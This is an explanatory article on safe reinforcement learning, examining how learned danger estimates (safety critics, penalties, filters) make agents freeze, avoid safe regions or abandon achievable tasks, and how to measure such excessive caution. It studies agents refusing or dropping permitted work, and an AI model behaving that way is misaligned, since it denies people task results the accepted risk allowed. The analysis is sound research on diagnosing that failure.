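# Excessive Caution in Agents Trained with Learned Danger Estimates

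## How a learned danger estimate steers an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This is a poor method when one error can wreck the machine or hurt a bystander, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning often train a second model to predict how likely each action is to end in disaster, and use its predictions to restrain the agent's choices. If this model exaggerates the danger, the agent may stop moving, avoid harmless parts of its surroundings, or drop a task it could have finished safely. How this happens depends on where the predictions come from and how they affect the agent's behaviour.

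A robot must cross a room to reach a door. An open stairwell fills the middle of the room, and the robot can take a short route along the stairwell's edge or a long route by the walls. In the notation of textbooks such as Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the state *s* is the robot's situation at one moment, for example its position and speed. An action *a* is a move available in that state, and the reward *r* is a number the robot receives after the move, for example a large positive number at the door and a small negative one for each second on the way. The policy π is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. The return is the total reward over a crossing, often with later rewards discounted, meaning multiplied by a factor a little below one for each step of delay.

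Nothing so far accounts for the robot falling down the stairs. The simplest addition is a catastrophe signal *c*(*s*), which is 1 in a state where the robot has fallen and 0 in every other state. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses such a signal because people can supply it more easily than a finely graded cost. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) uses one for a similar reason, since it is easier to see that a robot has fallen than to write down every condition that leads to a fall.

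### Spreading a rare signal backwards

A 0/1 signal gives the model few examples of failure. In a thousand crossings, the robot may collect a hundred thousand zeros and a handful of ones, and it receives each one at the bottom of the stairs, too late to help on that crossing. The signal is also zero at the edge of the stairs, just as it is by the wall. A model that learns from such data can be right almost every time by predicting safety everywhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) deals with the imbalance by keeping unsafe experiences in a separate memory and replaying them throughout training, since otherwise the predictor drifts towards the safe majority and forgets failures it has already seen. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent that learns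 only from its own experience of a 0/1 signal still has to fail a few times before it can learn anything about failing.

A safety critic makes better use of the few ones. It is a learned function, written here *Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*), that estimates the chance of catastrophe after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Srinivasan and colleagues built an early and influential version, which they named SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The critic obeys a recursion:

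*Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*) + (1 − *c*(*s*)) · γ<sub>C</sub> · E[*Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ<sub>C</sub> is a discount that applies only to danger. If a catastrophe has occurred, the danger is 1 and the sum stops. Otherwise, it is the discounted danger of the next step.

Suppose the short route crosses tile A, then tile B, then tile C at the edge. From C, the robot's next move ends in the stairwell one time in twenty and otherwise takes it clear. If γ<sub>C</sub> is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero, the first pass changes only the estimate for C, the only tile from which the robot can fall directly, to 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0) = 0.045. The second pass sets B's estimate to 0.9 × 0.045, and the third sets A's to 0.9 times B's.

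| | Tile A | Tile B | Tile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| After pass 3 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

After three passes, the robot gets a warning two tiles before the edge, where it can still turn. In practice, a neural network replaces the table and is trained on recorded steps to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion.

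The true chance of a fall is 0.05 from each of the three tiles, so discounting has lowered the estimate, and by more the further back the tile is. With γ<sub>C</sub> = 1 the recursion gives exactly the probability of ever falling, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. Discounting has the opposite effect on caution when the critic estimates the chance of success. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a discounted estimate of the probability of reaching the goal safely was too conservative until the method added a factor to compensate.

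The estimate also depends on the policy whose behaviour the critic learns from. If the critic learns from the stumbles of an early, half-random policy, its estimate can be high even for a careful step because of what that policy did next. To address this risk, Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on the behaviour of policies that the critic was already restraining. They did this in a practice environment where falls were tolerable, then kept the critic in place while the agent learned a new, riskier task.

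### The constrained problem

With a danger estimate, the designer can pose a constrained decision problem in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose probability of catastrophe does not exceed a failure limit χ.

maximise return(π) subject to P(catastrophe under π) ≤ χ

This is called a constrained Markov decision process. When harm comes in degrees, the total expected harm replaces the probability, and a cost budget replaces χ.

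Suppose the short route gives the robot an average return of 8, after accounting for occasional falls, and the long route gives 6. The designer accepts a fall in at most one crossing in ten. The short route's true danger is 0.05, so it is allowed, and its higher return makes it the right choice. Now suppose the critic overestimates the short route's danger fivefold, at 0.25, and correctly estimates the long route's danger at 0. The robot's choice then depends on how the estimate is used.

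### Penalty, adjustable weight, filter

The most direct way is to subtract a danger penalty, λ times the danger estimate, from the reward and leave the learning algorithm otherwise unchanged. The "intrinsic fear" method of 2016 does this. Suppose the robot receives the penalty once, where the two routes part, and the penalty weight λ is 20. With an accurate estimate of 0.05, the short route is worth 8 − 20 × 0.05 = 7, more than the 6 for the route by the wall. With the exaggerated estimate of 0.25, the short route is worth 8 − 20 × 0.25 = 3, so the robot always goes round by the wall.

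That sum does not include the failure limit of one in ten. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make this their main objection to fixed penalties: the weight sets an exchange rate between reward and harm, and the resulting level of harm is a by-product. In their small example, which minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x* between 0 and π/2 while sin *x* should stay under some level, no weight *c* gives the right answer. Below *c* = 1 the solution ignores the limit, and above it the solution stays further under the limit than required, at a large loss in the objective. *CSPO* (2026) adds that penalty methods often need large weights to enforce a limit, and that these can make behaviour overly conservative.

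A second approach keeps the limit in the formula and adjusts the weight during training. The agent maximises return − λ(*D* − χ), where *D* is the danger of its current policy, and after each round λ changes in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*D* − χ))

The weight λ rises when the estimated danger exceeds the limit and falls towards zero when it is below the limit, at a speed set by the step size η. With an accurate estimate of 0.05, the robot is under its limit, so λ goes to zero and the robot takes the short route. With an exaggerated estimate of 0.25 and η = 10, each round on the short route raises λ by 1.5. Once λ passes 8, the penalty of 0.25λ outweighs the 2 points that the short route gains, and the robot switches to the long route. There λ falls by 1 a round until the short route has the higher penalised return again. The robot therefore takes the short route in only about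 40% of crossings, because 0.4 × 0.25 is exactly the permitted 0.10. Its average return is 6.8, and the robot falls in 2% of crossings, although the designer would have accepted 10%.

The effect of the critic's error on λ depends on where *D* comes from. If the designer updates λ from counted falls, the robot's true fall rate of 5% is below the limit, so λ drops to zero and the critic's error does no harm through λ. But counts of rare events are noisy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues start with the failures counted in the previous round and add the critic's prediction of how the next policy will change that number.

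Both of these methods act on averages over many crossings, whereas a filter checks each move. The usual reason for using a filter, given in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), is that a constraint on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that scores the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe one, and a mechanism that decides when to switch. With a learned critic as the monitor, the filter blocks any action whose danger estimate exceeds a threshold ε. SQRL then samples from the remaining actions, Bharadhwaj and colleagues resample from the policy up to 100 times, and Thananjeyan and colleagues hand control to a separate recovery policy that has learned to reduce the danger estimate.

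With ε at 0.10, the accurate estimate allows the short route and the exaggerated one blocks it on every crossing. The exaggerated estimate also kept the agent off the short route under the fixed penalty, but there a large enough reward at the door would have outweighed the danger. The filter ignores reward, so the short route would stay closed even if it were worth 8,000. The threshold ε applies to a single move, while the failure limit χ covers a whole crossing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate), where γ is the ordinary discount. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 0.10 and a recent rate of 0.05, a move passes only if its danger estimate is at most 0.0005.

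Srinivasan and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold in a simulated world similar to the stairwell room. A noisy agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, indirect route. Over repeated trials, it consistently took the longer route with ε at 0.05 and the bridge with ε at 0.2. A critic that exaggerates danger unintentionally has the same effect as a lower threshold. Filters of this sort do reduce accidents. On one driving map in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a critic that learned alongside the agent cut safety violations by 87% and 83% compared with the two other methods that reliably solved the task.

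Few experiments compare all three approaches on one problem. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) does so for heating and cooling in simulated buildings, where the agent had to keep the temperature comfortable while minimizing energy and carbon costs. The paper compares the same learning algorithm trained with a fixed penalty, with an adjustable weight, and with a projection, which is related to the filter and replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicts to be acceptable. At the first check, the projected learner's comfort loss was about 150 times smaller than the other two learners'. After three million steps, the adjustable weight had the lowest total loss per step, at 0.028, against 0.047 for the fixed penalty and 0.057 for the projection. The projected learner still kept the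 rooms comfortable, but its energy and carbon costs had been rising since about 1.3 million steps.

Chen and colleagues could not establish why performance declined. One cause they suspect is that the learner credited the action it had proposed when the building had received a different one. Thananjeyan and colleagues had deliberately credited the proposed action so that the task policy would learn the consequences of its own proposals. Whether this practice caused the decline in the building is still an open question, and the comparison between the two systems has limits. Chen and colleagues used one simulator, with two runs per method at the longer training lengths. Violating their requirement was also far less serious than a catastrophe, and their projection relied on a thermal model, whereas the robot uses a learned critic. Their result does show that a restraint can keep meeting its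 requirement while performance declines.

### Calibration, and the case for overestimating

Calibration is how closely predicted danger matches what happens. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) require that when a safety predictor gives an event probability *p*, the event follows in about that share of cases. If about five in a hundred of the moves that the robot's critic rates at 0.05 lead to a fall, the critic is calibrated at that level. If one in a hundred does, it overestimates the danger, and if twenty do, it underestimates it. Calibration alone is not enough, because a critic that gave every move the building's average fall rate would be calibrated but would rate moves near the edge the same as moves near the wall.

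Many critics fail the test because of how their scores are defined. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) observe in *EigenSafe* that methods from control theory tend to produce a score, such as a margin from the boundary of the safe region, that has no fixed relation to the probability of failure. A threshold on such a score does not correspond to a definite number of falls per hundred crossings, and they consider this a partial cause of overly cautious policies.

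Learned estimates can also understate danger. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared two standard algorithms' cost estimates with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low. This happens because the agent selects among noisy estimates. For example, if two moves each have a true danger of 0.05, the critic's estimate for each might be 0.03 too high or too low, independently and with equal probability. An agent that picks the lower estimate gets 0.02 three times in four and 0.08 only when both estimates are too high, for an average of 0.035. The agent therefore tends to choose moves whose danger the critic underestimates, and the recursion carries the error back to earlier steps.

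Because a learned critic can underestimate danger, some methods deliberately push its estimates upwards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a conservative critic, whose objective raises the estimates for actions that the current policy favours but the data do not support. They prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe that rises with the sampling error and falls with the average amount of overestimation, so overestimating danger protects against the critic's mistakes. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar margin by training four critics and relying on the highest estimates, so that a single low estimate is less likely to let a dangerous action through.

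The other reason is that missing a danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Nesse (2018) uses this in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why bodies produce so much needless pain, cough and anxiety. When a response does little harm and a missed danger may be fatal, the best possible regulator gives many false alarms. Suppose repairs after a fall would cost the robot's owner the equivalent of 1,000 points, which the return leaves out, and the detour loses 2 points. The detour is then worth taking whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 2 in 1,000. If the true chance is 0.05, the robot should take the detour, although 95 of every 100 detours would be unnecessary.

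However, that argument only supports setting a low threshold on an accurate estimate. It gives no reason to distort the estimate, and Nesse adds that better information about the danger reduces false alarms without loss of safety. If a designer sets the threshold at one in 500 because falls are expensive, and then uses a critic that exaggerates the danger fivefold to allow for the critic's errors, the robot will turn back from any route where the true chance of a fall is above one in 2,500.

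## What makes caution excessive

Timidity is a loss of task success that the true danger does not justify. A robot that takes a longer route around a stairwell may be prudent or timid, and its behavior alone is not enough to tell which. The answer also depends on the true probability of a fall and how many falls the designer had agreed to accept. These two quantities and the agent's return are enough to define timidity.

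### The gap to the best permitted policy

Let *J*(π) be the average return of a policy π, and let *J*<sub>best</sub>(χ) be the return of the best permitted policy, which solves the constrained problem when the limit χ applies to the true danger and not to the critic's estimate. The agent's shortfall is

gap(π) = *J*<sub>best</sub>(χ) − *J*(π)

The short route's true danger of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.10, so the best permitted policy takes that route and gets a return of 8. The robot that the filter confined to the long route got 6, so its gap is 2. The robot with the adjustable penalty weight got 6.8, so its gap is 1.2. The formula does not use the critic's overestimate of 0.25.

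The gap between an agent's return and that of the best policy within the safety limit measures excessive caution only if the agent stays within the limit too, since a reckless policy can earn more than the best permitted one. The gap must also result from caution, because a weak motor or a poor learning algorithm lowers the return as well.

In one form of timidity, freezing, the agent stops or dithers because every available move has too high a danger estimate. The robot halts on tile B, loses a little reward each second, and ends with less than if it had never set out. In another form, region avoidance, the agent stays out of a whole part of the environment that the danger estimate wrongly marks as dangerous. The robot never goes near the stairwell, but it still reaches the door. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) calls this phobic avoidance and describes it in a simulated robot that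 could see its whole map. The robot made long detours although safe direct routes existed, because a learned aversive cost dominated its choice of each step.

Abandonment is giving up a goal that the agent could have reached within the failure limit. If someone locks the passage by the wall, the robot with the exaggerated estimate has no route left below its threshold. It stays where it started, with a return of 0 and a gap of 8. The critic's error is the same, but the robot now abandons the task instead of taking a detour.

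Success rates can hide the reward that agents lose through excessive caution. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a grid world with a valuable goal at the end of a lava-lined corridor and another, worth 15% as much, on open ground. Agents lost reward whenever threats came into view. As Prasad raised this penalty, the rate at which they chose the valuable goal fell from 0.73 to 0.00. Their task success held up, even though they had given up most of the available reward.

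### Caution that is not timidity

Stopping is sometimes right because no route is safe enough. If ice makes both routes more dangerous than the limit allows, the best permitted policy is to stay put, and a robot that does so has a gap of zero even if its critic exaggerates the danger. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, make this idea precise for a limit of zero. Their perfect filter overrides a move only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. A robot that stops only where such a filter would stop it is not too cautious. If the robot is already sliding towards the stairs, there may be no policy that can keep within the limit, in which case the gap is undefined.

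A very strict limit also causes detours, even when the critic is accurate. If the designer accepts one fall in 1,000 crossings, the robot goes round by the wall almost every time, and the highest return possible within the limit drops to about 6. Even if the limit seems absurd, these detours result from the designer's choice.

An agent that tolerates little danger and one that overestimates danger look alike in their behavior. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) varied the safety thresholds on a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. Low thresholds gave no violations but very poor coverage. Higher thresholds improved coverage but made the agent catastrophically less safe.

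A low tolerance for danger counts as timidity when it is stricter than the failure limit requires. The threshold Bharadhwaj and colleagues compute comes to 0.0005 per move for a limit of 0.10. Even with an accurate critic, every tile on the short route has a danger estimate far above that, so the robot would avoid a route that the limit permits and lose 2 points. More data will not help because the estimates are already right, so the designer has to change the threshold.

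Risk aversion is a third source of detours. Some designers limit the conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst fraction of outcomes, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Suppose a fall counts as a harm of 1 and the designer caps the average over the worst tenth of crossings at 0.10. If the agent falls in 5% of crossings on the short route, half of the worst tenth are falls. The average is then 0.5, so the cap rules out the short route even though the critic is accurate. The detour isn't excessive, because the best permitted policy must meet the same cap. If the designer had asked only for low average harm and an engineer had added the cap as a safety margin, the 2 lost points would be excessive caution.

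Finally, an agent may be unable to do the task. Howard describes a robot that faces two equally good corridors and replans at every step. Tiny changes, even in the order the planner lists its options, keep flipping the preferred first step, so the robot dithers. This resembles freezing, but it involves no danger estimate, and making the robot stick to its choice for a few steps would end it.

### Three hard cases

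Suppose a robot waits ten minutes at the edge of a stairwell and then crosses safely. If the reward subtracts 0.01 for each second, the wait loses 6 points and leaves a return of 2. If the edge was clear, the robot could have crossed at once for a return of 8, so its return is 6 below that of the best permitted policy. If people were blocking the edge, the best permitted policy would have gone round by the wall for a return of 6, and the gap is 4. Waiting was the right choice only if the wall route was closed too. If the reward has no penalty for time, the gap is zero in every case, so a designer who objects to the delay has to add a penalty for it.

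An agent under a 3% limit declines a task with a true 4% chance of disaster. If the limit applies to each attempt, the agent is right to decline. But the constrained problem in the previous section limits the average over many episodes, and under that rule the best policy attempts the task three times in four, since 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. An agent that always declines loses three quarters of the task's value. Few designers would want a robot to choose at random whether to do a dangerous job, so they should state the limit per attempt.

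In the last case, the agent overestimates danger but its behaviour is unaffected. Suppose the critic rates the short route at 0.09 when its true danger is 0.05, and the filter blocks anything above 0.10. The robot still takes the short route, as it should, so its gap is zero and it is not timid despite the badly calibrated critic. Gao and colleagues likewise hold that overestimating cost is not harmful in itself and that its effect depends on the state. If the designer tightened the limit to 0.08, the robot would become timid, because it would avoid the short route even though the true danger had not changed.

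### Replacing the estimate

The best permitted return is usually unknown, since finding it means solving the problem. A comparison gets round this. Train the agent with its learned estimate and record the return. Then substitute the true danger of each action, keep the limit, the reward, the algorithm and the amount of training, and train a new agent from scratch. The gap splits into two parts:

*J*<sub>best</sub> − *J*<sub>learned</sub> = (*J*<sub>best</sub> − *J*<sub>true</sub>) + (*J*<sub>true</sub> − *J*<sub>learned</sub>)

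The last bracket measures the loss caused by errors in the danger estimate. The other measures the loss that would remain even if the agent knew the danger perfectly, and further substitutions can show where that loss comes from.

| Why the task was not done | With the true estimate | What else would get it done |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated danger estimate | Done | Nothing further needed |
| Threshold tighter than the limit requires | Not done | A threshold that matches the limit |
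| Strict limit | Not done | A higher limit |
| Risk-averse criterion | Not done | A limit on average harm |
| No safe way | Not done | Only accepting the accidents |
| Inability | Not done | A better learner or machine |

Oh and colleagues give the test some theoretical support. They prove that a learner trained under a perfect filter approaches the return of the best safe policy if the learning algorithm converges and every episode starts in a safe state. The proof covers only a limit of zero, not limits such as 3% or 10%.

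The new agent has to be trained from scratch because avoidance can persist after its cause is removed. When Prasad removed the penalty from the most anxious agents and trained them further, they chose the valuable goal at a rate of only 0.20. Agents that were also trained with a graded penalty on the safe alternative reached 0.93. From the first result alone, the original penalty would have seemed to explain little of the avoidance.

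Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, ran a version of this test on agents that learn from recorded behaviour. They replaced a cost model learned from examples of unsafe behaviour with the true cost. On three tasks with a speed limit, agents performed almost equally well with either cost, although on one of them, a simulated swimmer, the learned model had only partly recovered the true costs. On two navigation tasks, agents using the learned cost behaved safely but earned less reward than those using the true cost. This fits the pattern of timidity if the agents using the true cost also stayed within their limit.

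Replacing a learned danger estimate with exact values can also show that the estimate is not at fault. Haroon and Fleming (2026) did this in *Certified Safety Curation*, using a method that gives more weight to safer moves in recorded data. The exact values did no better than the learned one on any of nine tasks, and on two of them an exact value led to costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. They conclude that the problem was reweighting single moves, which breaks up the longer manoeuvres that keep an agent safe.

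An agent may do better with the true danger estimate even if the learned one did not exaggerate the danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a biased model of the environment both lowered the return and caused more safety violations. The tester therefore also has to check whether the learned estimate was too high or too low.

Outside simulation the test is rarely possible, because nobody knows the true danger. To measure a 5% chance of falling with a standard error of one percentage point, an engineer would have to start the robot from the same tile about 475 times, and it would fall about 24 times. The estimate would also go out of date whenever the policy changed.

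A detailed simulator is the closest substitute for knowing the true danger. *C-MCTS* (2023) trains its safety critic in one, then uses the critic to cut dangerous branches from a planner's search. Any error in the simulator carries over into what is treated as the true danger.

Records of real behaviour avoid that problem. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compares the critic's output with the costs along recorded trajectories, and finds that the competing methods were over-conservative or unstable. But such records cover only the places the agent visits, so they contain little about routes it avoids.

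People can still judge whole episodes when no cost function exists. Haroon and Fleming checked a selection of training data against 200 yes-or-no judgements of whether an episode had exceeded its budget. Policies trained on the selected data stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. The judgements came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiment does not show how well human judges, who make mistakes, would do.

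A demonstration can also show that an agent is too cautious. If an operator drives the robot along the stairwell 29 times without a fall, the chance of a fall per crossing under that style of driving is below 0.10 with about 95% confidence. If the limit is 0.10, the operator's average return then estimates what a permitted policy can earn, and a robot that earns clearly less could do better within the limit. For a limit of one in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 crossings without a fall.

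### A threshold for artificial fear

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to produce anxious behaviour by changing one setting, a threshold β. Their agent walks through Sidewalk, a simulated street where stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty. A memory network was first given 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the fatal spot and 38 of harmless movement. It then scored how closely the learning agent's latest steps resembled the fatal sequences, and the agent lost reward when the score passed β. With a lower β, looser resemblances were enough to trigger the penalty.

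Sanchez and colleagues varied the threshold β from 0.25 to 0.95 and trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaging results over five runs and 1,000 episodes. Episodes could last up to 150 steps. They averaged 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60 and 108 at 0.95, compared with 115 with no fear signal. Sanchez and colleagues liken the low setting to generalised anxiety disorder. According to the theory they cite, patients with this disorder encode irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. They report that low thresholds kept the agent safer but limited what it could do.

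The results support this only weakly. Episodes were longest at the middle threshold, not the lowest, though the 7-step difference is within the reported spread of about 10. Episodes at both of these thresholds were at least 20 steps longer than at the high threshold. Mean task reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, and the agent without fear never reached the goal. The task was possible, since an offline method that learned from an optimal policy scored 0.769, but agents with and without fear fell short of that score by almost the same amount. Inability explains this shortfall at least as well as timidity does, and Sanchez and colleagues blame PPO's weak exploration for some of the failures.

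If β works as Sanchez and colleagues describe, the experiment varies the agents' tolerance for danger. The network and its scores stay the same, and only the level that triggers the penalty changes. But the comparison with anxiety rests on patients who overestimate danger, seeing it where there is none. To show that the network does the same, Sanchez and colleagues would have had to compare its scores with how often death followed. Their pseudocode also multiplies the score by β instead of using β as a threshold, and if the pseudocode is right, the agents at 0.25 were the least fearful.

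Inability doesn't explain the behavior of Prasad's anxious agents, since ordinary agents solved the same task every time. But Prasad, as in the other experiment, varied the weight of a penalty, and computed the threats in view exactly instead of using a learned estimate. A test of groundless fear would have to distort a danger estimate and then correct it, which neither experiment does.

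## Where exaggerated danger estimates come from

There are several possible reasons why the critic rates the robot's short route at 0.25 when its true danger is 0.05. Some critics overestimate danger because their designers train them to, and others because of the data or the policy they learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, for example, deliberately train their conservative critic to overestimate danger.

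### A critic trained to overestimate

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted their training objective from conservative Q-learning, a method for agents that learn from recorded data. That method lowers the estimated reward of actions the data do not support, so that the agent does not chase a reward that exists only in its own errors. For danger they reversed the sign. In each round of training, the critic's new estimates are the ones that minimise

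α · ( E<sub>data</sub>[*Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*)] − E<sub>policy</sub>[*Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*)] ) + ½ E<sub>data</sub>[( *Q*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*) − target )²]

The target is the right-hand side of the safety critic's recursion, calculated with the previous round's estimates. The squared term is the ordinary training loss for a safety critic. E<sub>policy</sub> takes its states from the records but its actions from the current policy. The minus sign means the total falls as these estimates rise, so training raises the estimates for the policy's actions. E<sub>data</sub> has the opposite effect and lowers the estimates for actions the agent actually took. The weight α sets how much both terms count relative to the squared error, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary safety critic.

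If the critic is a table with one entry per action, setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the new estimate:

estimate = target + α × ( policy's probability of the action ÷ its frequency in the data − 1 )

Suppose the robot's records show it turning towards the stairwell half the time at the point where the routes part, and the current policy does so 55% of the time. With α at 0.5, the estimate for that turn rises by 0.5 × (0.55 ÷ 0.50 − 1) = 0.05, which doubles it from 0.05 to 0.10. The estimate for the turn towards the wall changes by 0.5 × (0.45 ÷ 0.50 − 1) = −0.05, which takes it from zero to a negative number, so it is no longer a probability. The two changes cancel out when averaged over the recorded actions, but averaged over the policy's own choices they leave an overestimate of 0.55 × 0.05 − 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.005.

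The conservative critic therefore raises its danger estimates where the policy has moved away from the data, and adds nothing where the two agree. This is a sensible precaution, since the actions the policy now chooses more often have the least evidence behind them. But the addition can be huge. If the records contained the stairwell turn only 1% of the time and the policy chose it 55% of the time, the formula would add 27. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the estimate at 1, so the critic would treat the turn as certain to end in disaster. The recursion also passes part of each addition back to the steps that lead to the action.

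The table formula describes a neural network only loosely, because changing one estimate shifts others near it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used an α of 0.5 and found almost the same performance at 0.05 and 5, although in a table the addition would be a hundred times larger at 5 than at 0.05. This may be because they limit how far each update can move the policy, which keeps the ratio in the formula close to 1 for recent data.

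### How an overestimate uses up the failure limit

The proof of the failure bound applies the filter's threshold, (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate), to an action's extra danger, which is its estimate minus the average estimate for the previous policy's actions in the same state. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

recent failure rate + estimated extra danger ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ χ

With γ at 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies by 100, because a small danger at every step adds up over roughly a hundred steps. If the estimate of extra danger is too high by Δ on average, the true quantities have to meet a tighter condition:

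recent failure rate + true extra danger ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ζ is the error in the recent failure rate, which the agent estimates by counting its failures.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ at 0.03 in their main comparison. If the count is exact, an average overestimate of 0.0001 lowers the effective limit from 3% to 2%. An average of 0.0003 lowers it to zero, and 0.0006 lowers it to −3%, which no policy can meet. The robot's small drift from 50% to 55% produced an overestimate of 0.005 at a single tile. If one tile in 17 had the same drift and the rest had none, the average overestimate would be about 0.0003.

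A little overestimation is useful because failure counts are noisy. If the true failure rate is 3% and the agent measures it over 100 episodes, the measured rate is typically off by about 1.7 percentage points, and an overestimate of 0.00017 makes up for that. But an overestimate less than twice as large is enough to use up the entire limit.

The limit may also shrink during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that total failures grow more slowly than experience if the designer lowers χ in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds. A limit that starts at 3% would be 0.3% after 100 rounds, and an overestimate of 0.00003 would use it up.

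Their failure bound also allows for the change in the policy from one update to the next. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ ÷ (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε<sub>C</sub> ÷ (1 − γ)²

The number δ caps the size of each policy update, and ε<sub>C</sub> is the largest average extra danger in any state under the new policy. At the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 × ε<sub>C</sub>. Since ε<sub>C</sub> is guaranteed only to be at most 2, that term could reach 2,800 in a bound on a probability. Cancelling 2,800 would take an average overestimate above 28, about 90,000 times the amount that uses up the 3% limit, but the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. The theorem does establish how much a given overestimate lowers the bound, but with these settings it cannot certify any useful failure rate unless someone can show that ε<sub>C</sub>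 is tiny.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound how much return the agent loses by being careful. After *T* updates of the policy,

*J*<sub>best</sub> − *J*<sub>T</sub> ≤ log|*A*| ÷ (η*T*) + 1 ÷ ((1 − γ)²*T*) + *K* · (sum of the penalty weights so far) ÷ (η*T*)

where |*A*| is the number of actions and η is here the policy's learning rate. The first two terms apply to an agent without any safety constraint, and the third is the price of caution. Every term is divided by *T*, so the loss shrinks towards zero if the sum of the penalty weights stays bounded. From this they conclude that the constraint does not seriously slow learning. *K* can be as large as about 5,600 at their settings, so the third term may take a long time to become small.

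The proof assumes a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability, and assumes that all the scores start equal. It also requires α to be large enough for the failure bound to guarantee the limit χ, the condition that required an overestimate above 28. The required α grows as successive policies become more alike, because the conservative objective then adds less to the danger estimates.

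The most doubtful assumption concerns the penalty weight λ. A strictly decreasing λ does not guarantee that the sum is bounded, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that it does. If λ falls from 10 towards 2, the sum grows by at least 2 with every update, and the third term never drops below 2*K*/η. The loss vanishes only if λ falls towards zero, which happens only if the critic ends up rating the agent as comfortably within the limit. The robot with the exaggerated critic is a counterexample because its λ stayed around 8.

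The proof also compares the agent with the optimal policy, and it assumes that this policy satisfies an inequality that the filter guarantees only for actions it lets through. The comparison is therefore valid only if the optimal policy would also pass the filter. In the stairwell room it would not, because the best permitted policy takes the short route, which the critic's exaggerated danger estimates block. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case in which overestimation hurts the agent's performance most.

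A larger Δ even improves the guarantee, because the full expression for *K* contains the term −2Δ/(1 − γ). Bharadhwaj and colleagues note this and add that a large enough overestimate would make the critic reject every action, so the agent would stop.

### Other ways to get a high estimate

A designer can base the danger estimate on only the worst outcomes, as the conditional value at risk does. For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, such as a fall with probability *p*, the average over the worst fraction *q* of crossings is *p*/*q*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over the worst fifth raises the short route's estimate from 0.05 to 0.25, the exaggerated figure in the robot example. If the designer meant to limit how often the robot falls, this estimate is five times too high, even though the critic has made no error.

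Another approach is to train several critics and rely on the higher predictions. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train critics that differ only in their random starting weights, and use

estimate = mean of the critics + *k* × their standard deviation

Suppose four critics rate the danger of the short route at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is about 0.022, so adding *k* = 2 standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of 0.095, just inside a limit of 0.10. On a less familiar route with the same true danger, the four might give 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.15. The mean is again 0.05, but the estimate is now 0.17, so the agent avoids the route. The designer chooses *k*, but the amount added also depends on how much the critics disagree, so the largest additions fall on the places the agent knows least.

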